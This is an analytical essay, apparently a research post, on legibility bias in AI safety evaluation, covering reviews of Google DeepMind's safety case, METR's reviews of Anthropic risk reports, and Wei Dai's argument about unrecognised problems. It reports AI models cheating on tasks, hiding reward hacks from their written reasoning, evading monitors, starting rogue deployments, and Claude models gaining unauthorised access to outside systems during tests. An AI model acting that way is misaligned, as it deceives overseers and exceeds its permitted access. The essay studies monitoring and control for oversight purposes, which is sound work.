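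The reviewers listed 20 objections, or "defeaters", when they checked the argument's logic, and marked ten as already noted by Google DeepMind. Five of these concern the tests and five the comparison with human employees, including the worry that a company might save money by overseeing AI less closely. This is evidence against the idea that the developers overlooked oversight because it was hard to assess. According to the reviewers, though, the developers did miss that they had no evidence about how well the company's own reviewers and monitors worked.

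Google DeepMind called its defeaters (reasons the safety case might fail) important but said the case would still hold in the near future. It didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable. If there was a bias, it affected how the company weighed the problems more than whether it noticed them.

The reviewers weren't neutral either, since Robin Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0 and the review reports that the method worked well. Some of its criticisms are about form, such as that Google DeepMind's diagram doesn't follow the rules of the Claims Arguments Evidence notation. The main criticism doesn't depend on the method, since anyone can see that a paragraph of analogy isn't threat modelling. The review can't show that Assurance 2.0 finds more flaws than a careful reading would, because no second team reviewed the case without it.

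The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, as Nancy Leveson recommends. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this approach to a trial, in which the opposing biases of prosecution and defence partly cancel out. They cite an outside review that found a risk of accidental launch in a missile defence system. A participant attributed the discovery partly to the team having no wish to confirm that the system was safe. But critics looking for faults will find some in almost any safety case. By the reviewers' own standard of evidence, the length of their list is therefore only weak evidence against the safety case, and readers should judge each objection on its merits.

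### Why argue from inability?

Inability does seem to be the easiest safety argument to make. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, chose it for their template partly because it is the "simplest and best understood". They contrast it with control and trustworthiness arguments. A control argument accepts that the model could do harm without safeguards and claims that the safeguards would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument claims that the model would behave well even if it could do harm. According to Goemans and colleagues, developers of current systems rely largely on inability, whether they say so or not.

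Choosing the easiest sound argument isn't a bias. If a model can't do something, nobody needs to know whether it would try. But inability arguments only work for a limited time, because developers are trying to build more capable models. Situational awareness makes an AI agent more useful, so Google DeepMind has commercial reasons to develop it, even though its safety case relies partly on models lacking it.

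The case relies on human oversight as well as inability, and some of the reviewers noted that this makes it look like a control argument. A developer who made a control argument openly would have to describe the safeguards and test them, perhaps by having staff look for planted sabotage. In Google DeepMind's case, the same safeguards appear as a premise about how much stealth a model would need, and the tests don't check that premise. Calling the case an inability argument could therefore lead readers to examine the tests and neglect the oversight. Legibility bias could plausibly arise this way, but there is no evidence that Google DeepMind chose the argument for this reason or that it misled anyone.

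### Choosing tests that the model will fail

In an inability argument, the developer wants the model to fail. Goemans and colleagues warn that evaluators could have incentives to choose tasks the model does badly on, possibly because of commercial pressure to release it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest that confirmation bias could have the same effect without any dishonesty. An evaluator who believes a model is harmless may see nothing wrong with a very difficult test.

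Neither paper shows that developers do this. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to estimate the probability that the objection would hold up by asking 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small language model, to play experts in different fields. The estimate was 66%, give or take four percentage points over ten runs. The small spread shows only that the model's answers are consistent. The model also gave six of the other seven objections probabilities between 62% and 73%, which suggests that it hardly distinguished between them.

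Google DeepMind's choice of tests is some evidence that it didn't deliberately pick tests to favour its case. It published the decision sabotage results, which don't help that case, and acknowledged that its tests might be too hard or too specific. But it chose both the tasks and the pass marks, and described some of its thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary". Goemans and colleagues suggest asking outsiders to validate the choice of tasks. This would work best if the outsiders approved the tasks before anyone saw the results.

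### Reviewing the presentation instead of the argument

Reviewers can also be drawn to what is easy to assess. Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, say that the difficulty of extracting arguments from long documents may lead reviewers to do "superficial rounds of reviews" that focus mainly on presentation. If this is common, it would be good evidence of legibility bias in examination, because anyone can spot an undefined acronym without the knowledge of the system needed to find a false premise.

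The source that Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues cite makes a weaker claim. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a guide to a popular notation for safety cases, says that regular reviewers of such cases report difficulty working out what the argument is. This can often lead to rounds of comments about presentation rather than structure or content. The guide doesn't call these reviews superficial, and it gives no figures. Yu and colleagues also cite a 2007 paper by Tim Kelly, but the guide adopted his review process, so the two sources may not be independent.

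The guide also supports commenting on presentation first. Reviewers should understand the argument, then check that its parts connect, then that it is fully expressed, and only then look for reasons why it might be wrong. They should also check that the cited evidence exists and supports the claims. If an early step fails, there may be little point in continuing, because reviewers can't refute an argument they can't identify. The order is a problem only if reviewers run out of time or patience after the easy steps and approve the case anyway.

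*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) similarly warns that without a systematic process, confirmation bias and differences in reviewers' expertise can reduce the search for defeaters to a "superficial exercise". It reports that some organisations search only once, while others return to the riskiest parts.

The review of Google DeepMind's case suggests that it needn't take months to see past how a safety case is presented. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. Together they noticed many of the problems that the structured review later developed, and they could tell that the case was incomplete. They had studied the method the week before, and the more experienced reviewers spotted more. It also helped that Google DeepMind had set out its argument clearly enough for them to see which premise had no evidence.

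## METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case had little contact with the developer. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has had far more contact with Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026 it reviewed a series of Anthropic reports arguing that the company's Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. If reviewers neglect hard-to-read properties mainly because they can't see them, METR should have neglected those properties less.

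### What METR got to see

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerns Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic had argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible. It used "sabotage" to mean a misaligned model acting on its own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning the training data of future models. Anthropic based its argument on three claims about Opus 4: it was unreliable at complex tasks needing more than tens of minutes of independent work, it couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and it was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. Task scores can support the first claim fairly directly, but the other two are much harder to assess.

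Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft critique of it, and sample data from Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions its assessment would depend on, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. METR then asked for more detail on five subjects, including how Anthropic had checked the accuracy of its monitors and whether any employee had blown the whistle.

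METR tried to check Anthropic's answers to the checklist. It got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen those answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's. METR couldn't directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into the newer models.

### October 2025: reasoning that a model doesn't write down

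METR agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. Its main disagreement was about the evidence from the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working out an answer. Anthropic argued that a model with harmful motives would have revealed them in that text. METR accepted this for complicated plans but not for simple reasoning, which a model might do without writing anything down. It therefore thought Anthropic's conclusions about the model's tendencies and the reliability of monitoring might be overconfident.

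A question from METR led Anthropic to discover a mistake. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, a clean chain of thought is weaker evidence that the model has none. Anthropic first told METR that training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic checked and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and suggested steps to avoid the problem in future models. An outsider would have had trouble finding the mistake in a published document, because Anthropic itself had the wrong answer.

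METR examined monitoring in less depth. Anthropic sent evidence of its monitors' accuracy. METR considered testing the monitors with its own collection of misbehaving AI agents, but decided against it because the behaviours in the collection were too different from those the monitors were meant to detect. It recommended instead that Anthropic test the monitors itself, using models deliberately trained to misbehave or incidents that people had already found.

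### March 2026: how sensitive were the tests?

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and again found weaknesses in the reasoning. It was most concerned about the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, a set of tests and investigations meant to reveal harmful goals. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, and Anthropic hadn't analysed in depth how often this happened or how much it mattered.

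A hypothetical example shows why sensitivity matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful goals, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. If it catches 90% of models with such goals, a clean result lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If it catches only 30%, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 3.6%. A reader who sees only the clean result can't tell which case applies, so they can't tell how reassuring the result should be.

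METR had some evidence that the assessment was missing misbehaviour. While measuring how long a task each model could complete, it found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5, though it hadn't looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both. On another set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. This cheating doesn't amount to a plan for sabotage, but if the assessment missed mild misbehaviour, it could have missed something worse.

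Anthropic had reported a score for how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention, but it told METR privately that the experiments had methodological problems and that the true score was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. Anthropic also disclosed that an automated scan of the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power had failed to run on 4% of them. It had done a basic human check of those.

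METR recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of Claude Code, its coding agent, from 10% to nearer 100%. If the 10% were a random sample of sessions and the monitor detected every harmful session in it, Anthropic would have a 10% chance of noticing a single harmful session and a 65% chance of noticing at least one out of ten. If the monitor detected only half of the harmful sessions in the sample, those chances would be 5% and 40%. Such monitoring is therefore much more likely to catch a common problem than a rare one. METR also advised Anthropic to attack its own review processes to see whether they worked.

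Anthropic sent back a revised report six days after receiving a draft of the review. In an updated review, METR (2026) dropped two significant issues and six minor ones, most of which Anthropic could address by explaining its reasoning better or narrowing its claims. Six significant issues remained, including the sensitivity of the alignment assessment and the lack of direct measurements of how well the model could reason without showing it. Most of these needed new experiments, which would be hard to run in six days. The advice about the 10% also stayed in the updated review.

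These exchanges are a partial test of whether secrecy explains gaps in public documents. Private correspondence settled three of METR's points and made a fourth less severe. But METR says the passages Anthropic redacted from the public report didn't greatly influence its conclusions, and the most serious gaps were in work Anthropic hadn't done.

### A survey of 16 employees

METR next reviewed a different argument, made in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that they could no longer measure its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company, it was nowhere near automating AI research, and the risk from automated research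 of any kind was very low.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for such a researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools and the software around it. Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it met this threshold. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) and the earlier review of Opus 4.6 together show how the participants' answers led to the reported count of zero.

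| | Unlikely within three months | Likely | Already possible | No direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| After Anthropic's follow-up | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic contacted the five people who hadn't answered "unlikely" and said they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In March, METR wrote that all five had changed their answers. Further correspondence showed that one of them never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 out of 16.

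That correction matters much less than the problem with the answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic would have got the same reassuring result whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write any percentage. It also wanted a larger sample, but rated the small sample a minor issue and the answer options a significant one. That seems right, since a larger sample choosing "<50%" still wouldn't show whether employees thought the chance was 40% or close to zero.

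The follow-up could also have introduced bias, because Anthropic questioned only people whose answers implied a higher risk. Anyone whose misunderstanding of the question had made the risk look lower kept their original answer. METR had no particular reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

The survey's wording may also have affected the answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached ASL-4, a risk level in Anthropic's safety policy. The crucial question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR also doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because of its experience running randomised trials with software developers. It was especially sceptical of people's guesses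 about how much someone could achieve with a model that the people guessing hadn't used much.

Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in the argument, because AI could greatly speed up research without entirely replacing researchers. For example, it could run all the experiments while people chose the direction. That speedup might be enough to cause the harm Anthropic was worried about.

In its original review, METR (2026) concluded that the report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, and that METR would probably have disagreed with the claim based on the report's evidence alone. METR accepted the claim only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field.

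Anthropic was to make clear in the report that one respondent had never directly answered, and to describe the improvements to the software around the model as "modest", as the survey had. METR wrote an updated review on the assumption that Anthropic would make these changes, and removed one significant and one minor issue. The changes made the report more accurate but added no evidence about the model. METR therefore still concluded that the risk was very low, but that the report hadn't established this.

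The survey is probably the best candidate for legibility bias in Anthropic's reports. It turned a difficult judgement into an easy-to-read count. Anthropic also had messier information, including examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes, which METR found meaningful when it received them in correspondence. But Anthropic may have kept some of this information private for commercial reasons, and it may have used the survey simply because it was the quickest substitute for its usual tests, which were no longer informative. METR had said in March that more rigorous tests were still feasible, so the survey wasn't the only option.

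METR didn't show legibility bias. It asked for the survey's questions, found the flaws and gave the result little weight. People who read only METR's last line could still make the mistake METR avoided, because "METR agrees that the risk is very low" is as easy to quote as "none of the participants".

### Four companies at once

Also in May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR also drew on a separate exercise in which testers working inside Anthropic looked for weaknesses.

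METR assessed whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the evidence into means, motive and opportunity, and treated monitoring as part of opportunity because it affects whether an attempt would succeed. METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly could have started small rogue deployments, but couldn't have made them very hard to detect and shut down. It expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months as the models improved. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee and increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

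A review tied to a model's release can come months after the company starts using the model internally. This assessment addressed that weakness, because METR's process is meant to repeat periodically regardless of what the companies release. The companies had no right to approve the final report.

The companies had other kinds of control. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and the public might never have known that it took part. They could also redact or anonymise facts about themselves. METR says it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between them. Its access may have depended on this, but comparisons are one of the best aids readers have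 for judging a property that is hard to read. A buyer who learns that one company monitors much more of its agents' activity than another can tell that the second could do better.

### Employee-like access

The reviews of Anthropic's next Risk Report, from August 2026, show how much access matters. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work for METR as relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the review questions the methodology but affirms that the risk is low.

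Five days before that review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the evidence and report their conclusions. This is close to the remedy Brundage and colleagues proposed for secrecy.

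METR had deeper access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and wouldn't have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR had accused the February report of missing this possibility, a large speed-up before full automation. A survey about replacing entry-level researchers would have been a poor way to detect such a speed-up.

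Anthropic's policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which the company reaches when AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets METR's findings to mean that Anthropic had already met it.

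The public can't check much of the evidence behind these estimates. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the redactions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Redactions had hardly mattered to METR's conclusions in March, but in November readers had to take much more on trust.

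Giving a reviewer access can also expose problems before the reviewer has read anything. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Staff discovered the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident in it. A larger search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no others as serious.

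The fourth incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. When METR finished reviewing that model's sabotage report in March, its confidence rested partly on the public having used the model for weeks without a major incident. The January incident happened in testing, so it doesn't contradict this. But it shows that the absence of known incidents is weak evidence if nobody has searched thoroughly. METR had warned of this in October 2025, when it urged Anthropic to put more effort into collecting incidents. People took false comfort from the Nimrod's long flying record for a similar reason.

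### What the access didn't reach

A more serious lapse in coverage was outside METR's remit. Anthropic uses filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that these filters were not running on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. METR reviewed the February Risk Report in the last weeks of that period, but not its sections on chemical and biological weapons, because it says it lacks expertise in them. METR's review, though good, therefore gave no assurance about the safeguards against biological weapons. Anthropic says it now also works with other evaluators, including SecureBio.

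Anthropic has at least begun to document monitoring more fully. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes an appendix on the monitoring of internal use, with tests of its automated monitors and a section on limitations. METR had been asking for such tests since its first review, though Anthropic may have had other reasons to run them.

The table compares METR's five reviews of Anthropic's reports.

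| Published | Subject | Anthropic's control over publication | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Checked the text first, changed nothing | Very low |
| March 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Could veto, had one point reworded | Very low but not negligible |
| May 2026 | Automated research by Opus 4.6 | Could veto, redacted nothing | Very low, but not on the report's evidence |
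| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Could veto, redacted nothing | Low |
| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | Could redact private information | Low, with an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

None of these reviews records a change to a deployment decision. METR's questions led Anthropic to correct its reports and, in the case of training pressure, to propose changes to how it trains models. But Anthropic had already released Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.6 when METR published its reviews of them. If METR had disagreed with Anthropic's conclusions about those models, Anthropic could have withdrawn or restricted them, but nothing obliged it to.

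The timing also affected METR's conclusions. In May, it relied on months of public use to accept that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. METR says that before release, without that evidence, it would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the problems critical. The same report could therefore have failed a pre-release review. Earlier reviews are possible, since METR's June progress report (METR, 2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

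*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too closely tied to Anthropic to act as a check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat some personal ties as conflicts of interest.

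METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and publicly disagreed with the company about the threshold, which partly answers the charge about independence. The charge about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic invites the reviewers and sets the terms of their access, and METR has agreed with it on the level of risk in all five reviews, so nobody has yet seen what would happen if they disagreed about that. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request an outside review of the August report, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so.

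## The argument that unrecognised AI problems do not stop deployment

METR could at least say what was missing from Anthropic's evidence. In November 2025 the independent researcher Wei Dai argued that safety problems decision-makers don't recognise at all can make work on familiar problems useless or even harmful. Dai calls a problem illegible if company leaders and policymakers may miss it because it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. A legible problem can still be hard to assess. For example, the hospital's managers know that a tired clerk may miss an urgent letter, even if nobody has measured how often that happens.

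In outline, Dai argues that:

1. Leaders are unlikely to release an AI system, or allow its release, while a problem they understand appears unsolved.
2. They may well release it if the only unsolved problems are ones they don't recognise.
3. Solving a recognised problem can therefore bring the release forward, leaving less time to solve the hidden ones.
4. So work on recognised problems does little to prevent an existential catastrophe (one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects) and may make one more likely. Making hidden problems recognisable is worth more.

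Dai thinks that making a hidden problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it, presumably because leaders would then wait for a solution. Work on a problem can therefore turn from helpful to harmful once people recognise the problem, if other hidden problems remain.

Many readers asked Dai for examples and received a list of problems that Dai had tried to explain over the years. The list includes open questions in decision theory and in metaethics, the study of what moral claims mean and whether they can be true. It also includes the question of whether AI systems will be good enough at philosophy to help with safety research. If a company asked a model how later models should weigh the interests of future people against those of people alive now, the company could mistake a persuasive error for good advice, because there is no established answer to check it against.

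Another item on the list, AI systems manipulating people, is no longer very hidden. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that includes testing by outsiders. Dai acknowledges that some of the problems have become more legible.

### An example with numbers

Dai gives no figures, so the ones here are invented to show what the conclusion depends on. Suppose researchers will solve a recognised problem in ten years, or in six with extra work. Each year before release, there is a 5% chance that somebody solves a hidden problem. After release, the recognised problem has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it is still unsolved, and the hidden one 40%. The table gives the total chance of a catastrophe.

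| | Without the extra work | With the extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders wait until the recognised problem is solved | 23.9% | 29.4% |
| Leaders release after six years regardless | 43.5% | 29.4% |

If leaders wait, the extra work brings the release forward by four years and raises the risk by 5.5 percentage points, as Dai fears. If they don't wait, the work lowers the risk by 14.1 points. On these numbers, the extra work raises the expected risk only if leaders are more than about 72% likely to wait.

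### Do leaders wait?

Several people who commented on Dai's essay doubted the first step of its argument. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence, because the Pentagon may have thought the fault was easy to fix.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a better test of the argument, because OpenAI released the model despite understanding that its reasoning was hard to monitor. TNW (2026) reports that when the model tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that OpenAI calls this an open research priority. *astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki as writing that the company's ability to rely on monitoring a model's written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". Pachocki was also one of about forty researchers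 who in July 2025 asked developers to consider how easily they could monitor a model when deciding whether to deploy it.

The company may have considered the problem, as the forty researchers asked, and decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. The problem may also have delayed the release. But Astra shows that leaders can recognise a serious problem without treating it as a reason to stop.

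An earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, has a related ability. Cheng (2026) notes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that it is very good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could help a model mislead a monitor. Outsiders didn't know this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet. This fits Dai's second step, although Google might have known privately. The two releases suggest that a hidden problem doesn't stop a release, but that making it visible may not stop one either.

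Dai could reply that a problem isn't fully legible until leaders understand how bad it is. That would defend the first step of the argument, but few problems would then be legible yet, so the warning about working on legible problems would apply to very little current research. Another commenter thought the real obstacle was leaders' tolerance for risk, and expected competition to make them release a system even if somebody clearly showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, better explanations of the danger wouldn't help much, but cheaper safety measures might.

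This reply defeats Dai's claim as a general rule, because work on a recognised problem is likely to do harm only when that problem is holding up a release. It also weakens the claim that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it, since leaders might see the problem and deploy anyway. But Dai also wants to make problems visible because researchers and funders tend to neglect the same problems that leaders don't understand, and that reason holds even if leaders never delay a release.

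### Learning from easier problems

Another reply, which Dai attributes to the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that people may need to solve an easier problem first to learn how to solve a harder one. For example, making today's models behave well may teach researchers things they need to know to control much more capable models.

Suppose leaders in the invented example always wait, which is the case most favourable to Dai. The extra work would still lower the risk if what it taught researchers raised the yearly chance of solving the hidden problem from 5% to more than about 8.2%. Whether it would teach them enough depends on the hidden problem. Training a model to follow instructions might teach researchers a lot about keeping a more capable model under control, but it would probably teach them little about metaethics. Dai makes a similar point by asking whether some problems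 are even less legible than the one Christiano wants to reach. The reply therefore justifies some work on recognised problems, but it does not refute the argument.

A third reply is that "good things are good". The commenter who raised it was suspicious of any argument that people shouldn't make a plain improvement because others will respond badly to it, but didn't fully endorse the slogan and suggested that a more sophisticated answer would be to deal with the bad response itself. The slogan would justify far too much, and Dai made a good objection to it. People who make AI more capable could use the same slogan, since nearly everyone eventually wants AI that is both capable and safe.

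The argument has a limit, because leaders could change how they make decisions. Dai suggests that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't rely only on the problems they can see. A leader who accepted this could allow for unknown problems, perhaps by releasing a system to a small group first. Solving a recognised problem would then be less likely to lead to a full release.

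### When a fix hides the problem

One commenter worried instead that the methods people use to make progress on legible problems often make the illegible ones worse. The commenter's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People can only rate what they notice, so a model might learn to hide its mistakes instead of avoiding them. This objection doesn't depend on leaders delaying deployment, so the release of Astra isn't evidence against it.

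Google has published a small example of a fix that hid a problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally also affected the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the results from Google's longer safety report.

| Measure | Change over the training run |
|---|---|
| Hacking-related words in the model's reasoning | Down 61% |
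| Signs of hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

If the number of hacks in this run rose in line with the signs of hacking, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. Hacking-related words fell by 61%, so anyone who judged the run by the model's vocabulary would have thought that hacking was becoming much rarer. That figure also greatly overstates the fall in openly discussed hacks. The model may have become briefer or vaguer about its hacks, or the two measures may have picked up different things.

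Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning. Hacking-related language stayed roughly constant in that run, so the penalty probably caused the fall. The evidence that the penalty caused more hacking is weaker, because the comparison Cheng quotes covers only the language. Models can get better at hacking as training goes on, and this one might have done so without the penalty.

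The run was small, and the model wasn't part of any product. Silent hacking also wasn't a hidden problem in Dai's sense, since Google measured it, published the results and cited them as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Anthropic had also found possible pressure of this kind in its own training after METR asked about it. The example shows that a penalty can remove the visible signs of a problem without removing the problem, but it doesn't show how often safety work has this effect, or that anyone has released a model sooner because of it.

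Keeping penalties away from a model's written reasoning may not be enough to keep that reasoning accurate. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments with a different kind of penalty, which discourages a model from moving too far from its original behaviour. With this penalty, the model learned to hack while claiming in its written reasoning that it was solving the problem properly. However, the researchers found more misbehaviour of other kinds without the penalty, so it may also have had benefits.

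The commenter's worry is most plausible for fixes that train a model against a visible sign of bad behaviour, because the model can satisfy the training by removing only the sign. It is much less plausible for other work on recognised problems. Protecting a model's weights from theft, for example, does not train the model to hide anything.

### Which risks attract attention

Dai suggests that researchers and funders neglect problems that leaders don't understand. Two papers from 2026 make related claims about harms that develop slowly, but only one measures attention.

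In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) focus on deskilling, in which people lose abilities because they rely on AI, and on addiction to AI systems. They searched for keywords in technical reports and model cards from 2022 to 2025 for seven series of models, including GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten were about threats to cognitive or mental health. Two of the papers they found were about addiction, and none was about deskilling.

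A keyword search can miss papers that use other terms, and it can't distinguish a thorough study from a passing mention. For company documents, Chalkidis and Søgaard used "consideration" to cover discussing a risk, testing for it and intending to reduce it. But other terms would have to be very common to close the gap between ten papers and 2,000.

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five causes of the gap: regulation, commercial incentives, how "tangible" a risk is, the appeal of easy research problems, and industry's influence over universities. Tangibility, meaning how easily a risk can be identified, is close to legibility. An offensive answer appears on the screen, whereas a user's declining skill is hard to spot early on. They didn't test any of the five causes, and say their list relies heavily on their own perception.

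Tangibility doesn't explain the paper counts especially well. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe violent, sexual and illegal content as easy to identify, and false information as harder because checking it can take a lot of work and people may dispute the result. Yet false information was one of the two most studied areas, and harmful content came fourth, with far fewer papers. Commercial incentives explain this better, since customers want correct answers. Chalkidis and Søgaard also say that academics often lack the data to study some kinds of harmful content.

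Researchers could test the effect of ease of identification on research more directly by finding risks that had gained a first good benchmark. If the number of papers on those risks then rose faster than for similar risks without a benchmark, ease of identification would probably be part of the reason.

The other paper, *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), is about harms that build up through repeated use. Its hypothetical example is a person who keeps asking an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may make other explanations harder for the person to consider.

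Li and colleagues call the underestimation of such harms "trajectory neglect", and give three reasons the harms are hard to see. They lack a dramatic event to attract attention. Their causes are hard to separate, since an isolated user may have turned to an assistant because they were already isolated. They are also hard to measure, partly because an average can hide a badly affected group. If one user in ten lost ten points on a scale of wellbeing and the others each gained one, the average would fall by only 0.1.

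The paper argues for a position and doesn't measure how much attention different risks receive or test why those amounts differ. It also acknowledges that repeated use can be good for people, citing studies in which AI companions briefly reduced loneliness. Trajectory neglect is therefore a reasonable hypothesis about attention, but it has much less evidence behind it than the keyword counts provide for deskilling and addiction.

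Li and colleagues compare slow harms with catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic, which get attention because they are easy to imagine. But nobody can run a benchmark that measures the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic with any confidence, whereas researchers could test whether a group of doctors had lost some diagnostic skill after a year of using AI. If evaluators focus on the most vivid risks, they could neglect ones that are easier to measure, which is the opposite of legibility bias.

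Deskilling also isn't a good example of an illegible problem in Dai's sense. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, both deskilling and addiction have received considerable attention in universities and the media. Company leaders have presumably heard of both problems, but they keep releasing models.

### How much evidence regulators should demand

Demanding strong evidence can favour easily measured risks even if the person demanding it has no bias. Suppose two risks are real and equally serious, but a study has an 80% chance of detecting one and a 20% chance of detecting the other. After one study of each, a regulator who acts only on positive results is four times as likely to act on the first risk as on the second.

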